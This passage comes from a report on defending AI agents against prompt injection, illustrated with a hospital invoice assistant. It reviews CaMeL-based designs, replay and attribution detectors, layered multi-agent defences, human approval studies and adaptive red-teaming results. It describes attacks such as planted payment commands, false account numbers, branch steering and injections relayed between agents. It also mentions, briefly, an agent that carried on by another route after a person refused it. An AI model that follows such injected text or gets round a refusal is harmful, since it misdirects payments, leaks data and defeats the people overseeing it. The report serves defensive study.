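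These restrictions cause agents to fail some harmless tasks, and the number depends on the model and the type of work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to every agent in a group working on multi-step professional tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They also found a substantial loss on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, where the two strongest models again did better than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On new attack cases by Chang and colleagues, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the defences tested, 2.5% compared with 17.5% with no defence, but agents using it completed 27.5% of tasks. With PromptArmor, the judge that removes suspect text, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 90% of tasks. Stronger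 models seem to write better plans, so the loss may shrink further as models improve, but a hospital should expect agents to fail some tasks.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with CaMeL, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence. Extra tokens usually make responses slower and more expensive. Neelou and colleagues, who promote a rival approach, add that the operator has to rebuild the application around the planning program.

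False content can still get through. If the clerk asks for a summary, the reading model may repeat the false claim that the hospital agreed to a price rise. CaMeL will show it to the clerk, because displaying a summary breaks no rule. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this manipulation of the output as one of three gaps for companies to close. Another is that CaMeL treats the first request as safe, so a clerk who pastes a supplier's e-mail into it gives the attacker's text to the planning model. The third is side channels, which reveal information indirectly, for instance through how long a step takes.

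An attacker may also influence which of the planned steps the program takes. Suppose the program sends invoices above €10,000 to a manager and prepares smaller payments itself. If a malicious invoice for a larger amount tricks the reading model into returning €9,900, the payment bypasses the manager without any step being added to the plan. Researchers call this branch steering. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison warns that users who must approve too many actions start approving everything.

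### Designs that build on CaMeL

Each of three 2026 designs deals with a situation that the original CaMeL handles poorly.

The guarantee can fail in a group of agents even if every agent has CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a lead agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and the lead agent put the summary into its message to a third agent that handled notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and e-mailed the data to an outsider as well as the coworker. An invoice agent that reports to a payment agent could pass on an attacker's command in the same way.

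Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of labelled values. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the values. Across five models on the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without a defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and zero with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL's completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's. However, the attacks were fairly weak, since none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence.

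Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL discovers a forbidden payment only when the program reaches it, after spending time on the earlier steps. CaMeLoT turns the program into a map of every path it could take and uses a standard verification tool to test each path against the operator's rules. One of their rules concerns payments:

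AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and "tainted" means derived from untrusted text. The rule says that the agent may never send money if the recipient or the amount came from untrusted text. When a plan breaks a rule, the tool returns the path that breaks it, which the planning model can use to correct the plan.

This rule would stop the invoice assistant from making any payment whose amount came from the invoice. The hospital would have to take the amount from its own purchase order, which works for ordered goods but not for an electricity bill. It could instead allow untrusted amounts up to a limit and accept the risk of small overpayments.

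*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing. The planning model has to prepare for anything the screen might show, so its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the restriction. Policies are also harder to write, because a click may save a draft or send a payment depending on where it lands. In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan already included dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. An accounts office would therefore be safer with an assistant that calls the payment system directly.

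### Replaying a step to find its cause

Checks during the run leave the agent free to read a document and change its plan. AgentSentry, the defence that Zhang and colleagues developed, tries to establish whether a proposed action comes from the user's request or from a command in something the agent has read. After each tool result, it saves the agent's state and replays the next decision without carrying anything out. It varies the request and the document separately. The replacement request asks whether the document is trying to direct the agent, and the cleaned document leaves out any commands found this way. For an invoice with a hidden command, the replays might give:

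| Request | Invoice | Action the agent proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's own | Original | Pay the attacker |
| Clerk's own | Cleaned | Pay Northfield |
| Replacement | Original | Pay the attacker |
| Replacement | Cleaned | No payment |

The main test compares the first two rows. AgentSentry takes the share of replays in which the agent proposes the action with the original document and subtracts the share in which it does so with the cleaned one. Here the result is 1 − 0 = 1, so the payment to the attacker depends on the removed text. The test counts as positive only if the last two rows confirm this. AgentSentry also checks for a gradual shift over three successive tool results, because some attacks take effect only later.

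If AgentSentry finds an attack, the agent continues with the cleaned document. On AgentDojo's office tasks, no attack succeeded against either this full version or one that simply stopped the agent, but the full version completed 92.3% of attacked tasks, compared with 55.4% for the other.

With AgentSentry, none of 949 attacks across the whole benchmark succeeded on any of three models, and it wrongly intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. But 11 of 96 attacks succeeded in longer tasks, where injected text might take effect many steps after the agent read it.

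Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks specifically to beat AgentSentry. It stopped 17 of the 19 that worked without a defence. The other two presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. AgentSentry looks for text meant to control the agent, and an account number on an invoice is not that kind of text. The false number stays in the cleaned invoice, so the invoice seems to support the payment.

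The replays roughly double the running time. These are averages with Qwen3-Max:

| | Without a defence | With AgentSentry | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs | 26.4 seconds | 50.1 seconds | 23.7 seconds |
| Harmless runs | 17.1 seconds | 38.0 seconds | 20.9 seconds |

The two rows come from different sets of tasks, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of an attack. The second row matters more for an accounts office, since nearly all the invoices it receives are harmless. An extra 21 seconds would hardly matter if the assistant prepared payments overnight, but it would annoy a clerk waiting at a screen.

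### Checking only when untrusted text outweighs the request

CausalArmor avoids most of this delay by checking only actions that could do harm, such as sending a message or making a payment. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much each part of the input contributes to such an action. For an action Y and a part of the input X, the contribution is

Δ(X) = log P(Y | whole input) − log P(Y | input without X)

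CausalArmor checks an agent's proposed action by removing the user's request and each document in turn and measuring how much less likely the action becomes. A smaller model scores all these versions in one batch, based on the probability that a model would produce the action. The software divides each score by the length of the action so that long tool calls do not distort the comparison. If a document contributes more to the action than the user's request does, CausalArmor treats it as a possible attack. For example, if removing a clerk's request lowers the score for a payment by 0.2 and removing an invoice lowers it by 1.5, a larger model rewrites the invoice to remove any commands. The software also deletes the agent's reasoning since it read the invoice, because that reasoning may already rely on the attacker's claims. The agent then decides again.

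Most harmless tasks never reach CausalArmor's slow rewriting step. On AgentDojo, harmless runs took 1.22 to 1.30 times as long with CausalArmor as with no defence, compared with 1.78 to 2.44 times for PromptArmor and 4.67 to 5.82 times for DRIFT, which cleans every tool result and enforces rules at each turn. On a task that normally takes 20 seconds, CausalArmor would add 4 to 6 seconds, PromptArmor 16 to 29, and DRIFT 73 to 96. CausalArmor also kept attack success below 1% on all three models tested. On a harder test, in which another model wrote attacks to fit the conversation, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%.

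Zhang and colleagues got much worse results for CausalArmor when they compared it with their own system. About 12% of attacks succeeded, and CausalArmor wrongly intervened in 45% to 66% of harmless tasks. The two teams used different agent models, and developers usually set up their own system better than a rival's, so neither set of figures is a safe prediction for a new deployment.

Invoices may be especially difficult because the exact payment depends on an amount, and perhaps an account number, that appear only in the invoice. Removing even a genuine invoice would make that payment much less likely, so the invoice could outweigh the clerk's request even without an attack. The rewriting step should preserve the facts, but the office would lose much of the time saved. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that when the system flags many steps, the delay approaches that of constant cleaning.

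### Which attacks on the invoice assistant each defence stops

This table shows how each design would handle the four attacks on the invoice assistant. Its entries are inferred from how each defence works and from the tests above, because nobody has tested all the designs on such an assistant.

| Defence | Command to leak the supplier list | Command to pay the attacker | False account number | False statement in a summary |
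|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool for sending e-mail | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Payments only to registered accounts | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| CaMeL with a rule on payees | Stopped | Stopped, or the clerk decides | Stopped, or the clerk decides | Not stopped |
| AgentSentry | Usually stopped | Usually stopped | Often missed | Probably missed |
| CausalArmor | Usually stopped | Usually stopped | Uncertain | Not checked |

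The two simple permissions together stop the first three attacks with almost no delay, so they are the obvious place to start. The more elaborate defences are worth the extra delay when the assistant needs wider powers, such as writing to suppliers or paying new ones. None of the five defences stops the false statement. The software has to catch it by comparing the invoice with something the attacker could not write, such as the hospital's copy of the contract.

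### Layers in a group of agents

Larger organisations may divide such work among several agents. Paul and Nandy's study, published in September 2026, tested six agents that analysed financial documents together. One agent coordinated the others, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. The researchers tried 14 attack routes with 50 injections each and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. They ran every attack on three models, all now old, and reported the highest success rate.

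They then added four defences. Each message between agents carries a cryptographic signature and a record of its origin. A small screening model and some fixed checks inspect each message. Permissions limit each agent to its role, and a monitor looks for unusual communication patterns.

| Defence | Attacks in user input | In tool outputs | In messages between agents | On the coordinating agent | Added time |
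|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | – |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 3 ms per message |
| Screening of each message | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 12 ms per message |
| Permissions by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | None |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | None, because it runs alongside |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 15 ms per message |

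Screening and signatures stop different attacks. Screening tool outputs, such as invoices, removes most of the commands inside them. Signatures don't stop those commands, but they protect against messages forged to look as if they came from another agent. A signature proves only who sent a message, so if the invoice agent accepts a false account number, it will still sign the message containing it.

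A task with 15 messages takes 225 milliseconds longer (15 messages × 15 milliseconds), which adds 4.7% to the original 4.8 seconds. Paul and Nandy report that all four layers together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The category figures in the last row average 3.2% when weighted like the original 31.2%, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong. Either way, a few percent of attacks still succeed, and the researchers expect attackers who adapt to the defences to succeed more often.

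The delay is small because no layer makes the task wait for a call to another large model. But the monitor runs alongside the agents, so it could raise the alarm after a payment has gone out, unless the payment software waits for the monitor's result.

False alarms could take more time than the checks. The screening model wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless inputs. If that rate applies independently to each of 15 messages, about 29% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm. If a clerk has to look into each alarm, that will take far longer than 225 milliseconds.

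## Human approval of consequential actions

Some of these defences end by asking a person to decide. CaMeL can refer a doubtful payment to the clerk, and many agents ask before they send, pay or delete anything. Asking takes time, and people sometimes decide wrongly. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues measured the delay and the errors in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests from an agent that handled e-mail, documents and purchases. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. With a conventional prompt, which gives a short description of the next action, volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden requests and refused 8% of the legitimate ones. The median decision took 16.3 seconds.

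### What the reviewer sees

In one of the study's examples, a user asks the agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user wants the auditor to receive a file, and the name looks ordinary, so the user cannot tell from the request that the file contains the raw rows.

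An injection can also distort the approval request. If the model writes the description after reading the attacker's text, it may repeat the attacker's claims as fact. Doctronic's summary, for example, presented a tripled opioid dose as the system's own advice. An injection could also make the agent send dozens of harmless requests first, so that the reviewer is approving out of habit when the harmful one arrives. If the agent can change the action after approval, it can do something the reviewer never approved. SecureClaw's final check, which compares the request with what the policy engine approved, would prevent this for human approvals too.

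For the hospital's invoice assistant, an informed approval would need more than the agent's own account:

| What the agent reports | What the clerk needs to see |
|---|---|
| "Pay Northfield €4,200" | The exact payment, with the full account number beside the one in the hospital's register |
| "Northfield has changed banks" | Where the claim comes from (here, a line in the invoice) and whether the hospital's own records confirm it |
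| "The invoice matches the order" | The original invoice and the purchase order |

Since the original may contain white text that the clerk can't see, the screen should also show the text that the model received.

Hossain and colleagues gave each group of 20 volunteers a different amount of this information:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
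|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the steps behind it | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last version, the screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. A separate program tracked where each file came from, so this information did not depend on the agent's account. Most of the improvement came from supplying the evidence at all. Whether linking it helped further is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with the linked version and 7 of 30 with the log.

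Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests, although half of the requests they saw were forbidden. A clerk who sees one forbidden request a year has much less reason to check each request closely.

### Frequent prompts

Hospital staff have long dismissed software warnings. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the prescribing software shows an alert, which the doctor can usually override. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled the published studies and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports a higher rate for allergy alerts. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 such alerts in 2023, including 98.5% of those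 where the recorded reaction was life-threatening.

Doctors may have good reasons for overriding many alerts. They may know about the interaction and plan to monitor it, or the patient may have taken the drug safely before. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, an older study of American primary care, reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate. Across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. But a doctor who is usually right to dismiss alerts may also dismiss one that matters.

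Users of Anthropic's coding agent also approve most permission prompts, 97% according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, so this figure is as ambiguous as the override rates. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

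Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with that check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A bank clerk who must answer for a wrong payment would probably check more carefully. Still, the decline in the testers' performance over a session is a reason for concern in any office that plans to have a clerk approve every step.

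Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

### Wrong advice that looks right

A doctor who reads a recommendation in full may still approve it when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3%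 to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an assistant's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician was right and the assistant was wrong, physicians who saw no support for the assistant's answer in the citations kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported the assistant kept theirs in 8 of 23.

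These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged the citations, so the study can't prove that the citations changed their minds. Still, an attacker who plants a forged guideline supplies this kind of support. A link to the source helps little unless the doctor can also see who could have written or altered the source.

Experts do not always defer to AI advice so easily. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the percentage is not comparable with the mammogram figures. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

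None of these three experiments involved an attacker. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks to complete with agents that the researchers had compromised, and later asked whether anything had seemed unusual. With a general warning at the start, people noticed something in 8.6% of cases. A reminder beside each answer raised this to 20%. An alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%, so most people still noticed nothing, and software can show such an alert only if it has already found the output suspicious. Participants rated writing a medical report from a tampered questionnaire as the most dangerous task, and they noticed something in 7.3% of those cases.

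A lawyer who approves a case summary also has to judge whether the cited passages support it, and may well make the same kind of mistake. The medical figures can't be used to predict how often that would happen.

### Fewer and better requests

An operator can require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo or could do serious damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. With permissions fixed in advance, the invoice assistant could look up suppliers and draft payments without approval, and the clerk would see only requests to release money.

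Narrower alerts seem to get more attention. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, the software warned about certain painkillers only when the patient's genes affected how the body handles them. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), compared with about 20% of ordinary interaction alerts in the pooled studies. The drugs and clinicians differed, so the comparison is rough.

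But fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action let 40% of those seven through. Others, who first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18 but let 60% through. They had mostly chosen to be asked each time, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Operators should therefore decide which actions need approval based on the harm they could do, rather than leave the choice to each user.

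Grouping requests into a plan also reduces interruptions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of its agent's plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that people read plans, though many of the rejections probably concern the plan's quality. The agent may read the attacker's text after the user approves a plan, so approval protects against injection only if software then holds the agent to the plan, as CaMeL does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists permission for a whole session as a common way to reduce prompts, but this kind of permission gives the reviewer no plan to check.

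Checking an agent's work only at the end of a long task can waste time, because the agent may have built on an earlier mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) placed checks at calculated points during the task. Their 48 participants finished 13.54% sooner than with a single final check, and 39 of them preferred the intermediate checks. The participants were correcting ordinary mistakes, not looking for attacks. An accounts office could check each batch of invoices before the assistant drafts the payments, then review the day's payments in one list, with any unfamiliar account number at the top.

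A refusal also has to stop the agent from getting the same result another way. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If a clerk refuses a payment, the software should block other ways of paying the same account until someone has investigated.

### A second reviewer

The most serious actions may justify a second reviewer. If two reviewers each approved 24.2% of forbidden requests, the rate in the best version of the Hossain test, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only 5.9%. But two people who read the same misleading summary will tend to make the same mistake, so the second reviewer should start from the original document or telephone the supplier on a number already in the register.

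A hospital in Shanghai uses pharmacists in this role. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged in 2024. The share of prescriptions stopped was 1% where the doctor could ignore the alert, 54% where the doctor had to revise the prescription or give a reason, and 97% where revision was compulsory. The alert levels covered different kinds of problem, so the stricter requirements may not explain the whole difference.

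If a doctor gave a reason and a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist reviewed the prescription, but only 1,384 prescriptions met both conditions. The software let a prescription through if the pharmacist did not answer within 30 seconds, which happened 295 times. Pharmacists objected 220 times. Doctors rejected 60 of those objections, and 58 of those 60 prescriptions went out.

The 30-second limit limits delays in a busy clinic, but it treats no response as approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead recommends that agents pause if nobody responds. A proper check also takes longer than 30 seconds. In *Development, Validation, and Assessment of Clinical Impact of Real-time Alerts*, a study of duplicate opioid orders, a pharmacist needed an average of 5 minutes when no change was necessary and 21 minutes when the case required a call to a doctor or nurse.

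### Time to undo an action

Some actions don't need approval beforehand because the office can reverse them. If the assistant deletes an invoice, the software can keep a copy for 30 days, and nobody has to wait. The software can delay other actions, for example by keeping an e-mail in the outbox for a minute or a payment in a queue until the evening. The clerk can then still cancel them, but the recipient has to wait.

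An undo window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. The software should send a record of each action to a person who can cancel it, and that record should come from the tool call, not from the model's own account. A one-minute window helps only someone already at the screen, while holding a payment until the evening gives a colleague time to compare it with the order. The agent must not be able to shorten the window or erase the saved copies, because an injection could make it do so. Sending a patient's records to an outsider cannot be undone once they have been read, nor can giving a drug once the patient has swallowed it, so both actions still need approval first.

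The time varies from seconds to weeks:

| Arrangement | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | About 8 seconds each | Average in Yan's test |
| Approving with linked evidence | 33 seconds | Median in the test by Hossain and colleagues |
| Second reviewer | 5 to 21 minutes, plus any wait for the reviewer | Pharmacists' averages for opioid alerts |
| One daily list | Up to a day | Illustrative schedule |
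| Undo window | A minute for an e-mail, hours for a payment, weeks for a deleted file | Illustrative settings |

### Safeguard or signature

Many doctors regard a professional's sign-off as the essential safeguard. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* states that continuous physician supervision "remains essential" when language models support clinical work. Utah similarly let the Doctronic pilot continue because a doctor still approved every renewal. The best argument for this view is that a professional can obtain information the attacker could not have written. A doctor can examine the patient, and a lawyer can open the exhibit that a summary left out. Both also have the authority to refuse, and both could lose their licences over a bad decision.

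Sceptics reply that the signature mainly shifts blame to the doctor. Even if the doctor has only eight seconds and the system's own summary to judge an action by, the supplier can still point to the doctor's approval when something goes wrong. *The human in the loop illusion*, published in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues that human approval of agents' actions is not working as a meaningful control.

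The evidence supports the sceptics about quick, repeated approvals. These experiments measured what people noticed and decided, so they do not settle who is blamed for mistakes. Adding a professional does not always improve the result, either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors using GPT-4 managed cases better than doctors without it, but took longer and did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone. That trial used ordinary cases, though, and independent information should matter most during an attack. Even Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

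The protection a sign-off provides depends largely on how much time the organisation allows for it. Suppose a clinic's assistant prepares 200 prescription renewals a day. A doctor who spends 16 seconds on each can approve them all in under an hour. At 33 seconds each, the work takes almost two hours, and at five minutes, nearly 17. If the clinic allows only one hour, it can't expect the doctor to open the records behind every renewal. It would get more protection by having software handle the routine renewals within fixed limits, so that the doctor can spend the hour on the dozen that most need a proper check.

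## Testing a system before and after release

A clinic can only decide which renewals need the doctor's hour if it knows which attacks its software already stops. Evidence of this kind, gathered before and after release, is called assurance. Producing it takes six steps:

1. List every input that an outsider could write, and the harm that each could cause. Engineers call this threat modelling.
2. Write attack cases for those harms, with harmless cases to go beside them.
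3. Run the cases on the complete system.
4. Have skilled attackers revise the attacks until they succeed or run out of time. This is red teaming.
5. Fix what failed and repeat steps 3 and 4.
6. Retest after every change to the model or its prompt, monitor the live system and rehearse an incident.

### Choosing what to test

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports an assessment of 100 agents whose method is a simple starting point for testing. The assessors scored each agent on its attack surface (the ways an attacker could get in), its blast radius (the damage a hijacked agent could do) and its defences. For a hospital's referral assistant, the attack surface includes the referral letter, the patient's earlier records and the triage rules. A hijacked assistant could put the patient in the wrong place in the queue, or leak other patients'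 records if it can search them.

Each test case pairs one route an attacker could use to insert text with one harm. For example, a letter might falsely state that a specialist has already ruled out heart disease, and the attack succeeds if the assistant rates an urgent case as routine. The hospital should write down what counts as a successful attack before the test, because testers may be tempted to excuse a borderline failure afterwards.

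Test cases should resemble the hospital's own work. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend triage cases that match the mix of patients in the department that will use the model. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of how medical models handle altered or misleading input, and judged that only 11 used scenarios a clinician might plausibly meet. Nearly all the studies tested a single moment, although a real diagnosis develops over days or weeks.

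That count needs care in a discussion of security because the reviewers classed deliberate deception as implausible, and rejected 15 studies for that reason out of the 19 they rejected outright. The rejected studies include the experiment with instructions hidden in cancer images and what appears to be an early version of the JAMA Network Open chatbot study. A test of prompt injection has to include deception, but the rest of the test should still be realistic. A forged specialist's opinion in a realistic letter is a better test than a crude command in an exam question. The reviewers also left out tools that only summarise, so their review does not cover one of the most common uses in hospitals.

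A bank or law firm can test its system with types of attack found in other industries. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, by the cloud company Lambda, reports that a false claim of prior approval worked on both an expense-approval agent and one that reordered industrial supplies. But only four of the ten groups of successful attacks spread across roles in this way, so borrowed test cases can't replace the firm's own. About 15% of the successful attacks were under 100 characters long, short enough to fit in many payment descriptions.

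Tests need harmless cases as much as attacks, because an assistant that rejects every loan application would pass a test containing only attacks. The software company Taktile (2026) includes both in its finance test and scores each case on whether the agent behaved as a financial institution would want.

### Testing the whole system

A test of the model alone would have missed the vLex flaw, which was in the website. Testing therefore has to include the search software, the filters, the tools, the user interface and the person who approves serious actions.

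A model's resistance to prompt injection also depends on the setting in which it works. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, by manveerc, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, like Opus 4.6, resisted every attack in Anthropic's coding tests. When Sonnet 4.6 operated a computer screen, however, 8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt, even with all safeguards on. A hospital therefore can't assume that an assistant that clicks through patient records will resist attacks as well as the model did in its supplier's coding tests.

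*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by the network company Cisco, ranked commercial models in a different order after several turns of pressure than after a single message. A chatbot that talks with patients therefore needs to be tested over several turns.

Goh and colleagues propose dividing the work inside a hospital. The IT security team checks where the model came from and whether it contains hidden triggers, while the clinical governance committee oversees the tests of medical performance. A model that passes the early checks but fails a later one should go to a more senior investigation instead of simply being rejected, because the failure may be a sign of tampering. The first release covers a narrow set of functions, so that staff can see how the system behaves before it gets wider access. Nobody has yet compared this proposal with other arrangements. A hospital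 that adopts it should also test the model against injection attacks before release.

### Why fixed attack lists mislead

The easiest test is to try a list of known attacks. Until 2025 most researchers tested this way, and many reported that their defences stopped nearly all the attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of those defences with attacks that adapted to each one. In their automated attacks, a program proposes several versions of an attack, scores how close each came to success, and uses the best to write the next round.

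The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences, which covered jailbreaks and prompt injection. The new attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls, let through 76% of attacks from a program that had no information about MELON and 95% from one that had it.

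The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers around trusted text, or the task repeated after the document | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
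| Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard, a screening model | 0% | 28.0% | *AutoDojo* |

Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, compared with 28.0% in *AutoDojo*, which used few attempts to save resources. The base models also differed. An adaptive attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker's effort as well as on the defence, and a supplier who quotes one should also state how many attempts the attacker had and what the attacker knew. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that defences on a small open model let through up to 50.0% of adaptive attacks, despite low success rates for fixed ones.

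A failed adaptive attack can mislead too. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method, reports testing its own model with an automated attacker that never came close enough to success to learn anything. The paper does not count this as evidence that the model can resist adaptive attacks. Likewise, if a supplier's red team finds nothing in a week, a buyer should not count that as evidence that the system can resist them.

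Progent, one defence outside the model, did better. It checks an agent's tool calls against rules, and in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) it cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically to beat Progent did no better, but this was a single handmade attack, so the result is encouraging rather than conclusive. With Progent, the agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls, and its completion rate on office tasks fell from 56.3% to 28.5%.

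These laboratory attackers have advantages that real ones may lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and their automated attackers could see the result of each attempt. Someone who sends a hospital a false referral learns little beyond the appointment date. A criminal attacking a bank can learn more by opening an account, sending transfers to it and watching how the assistant responds. An opponent in a lawsuit may be able to subscribe to the same document tool as the other side and test attacks privately. Banks and law firms therefore have more reason than hospitals to plan for adaptive attacks, although a hospital with a public chatbot is in much the same position as a bank.

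### Attackers improve along with models

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Every model failed at least once. By autumn 2026, attacks written for the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study from November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues asked whether the low rate meant the problem was solved. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent does a task for a user and, near the end, encounters text planted by an attacker. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record a set of blood pressure readings. An attack counted as successful only if the agent made the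 tool call the attacker intended, with almost every detail correct.

The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and copied each other's best attempts. Together they had up to 320 attempts at each scenario. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, the agents broke 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320.

The researchers switched off the defences that Google runs around the model. They also chose harmless actions so that the model could not resist the attacks by recognising the actions as dangerous. A finished product should therefore resist attacks better. However, when three weaker Gemini models acted as attackers, none succeeded in any scenario against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, so a company that had tested only with those models would have found no vulnerabilities.

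### FrontierBreach

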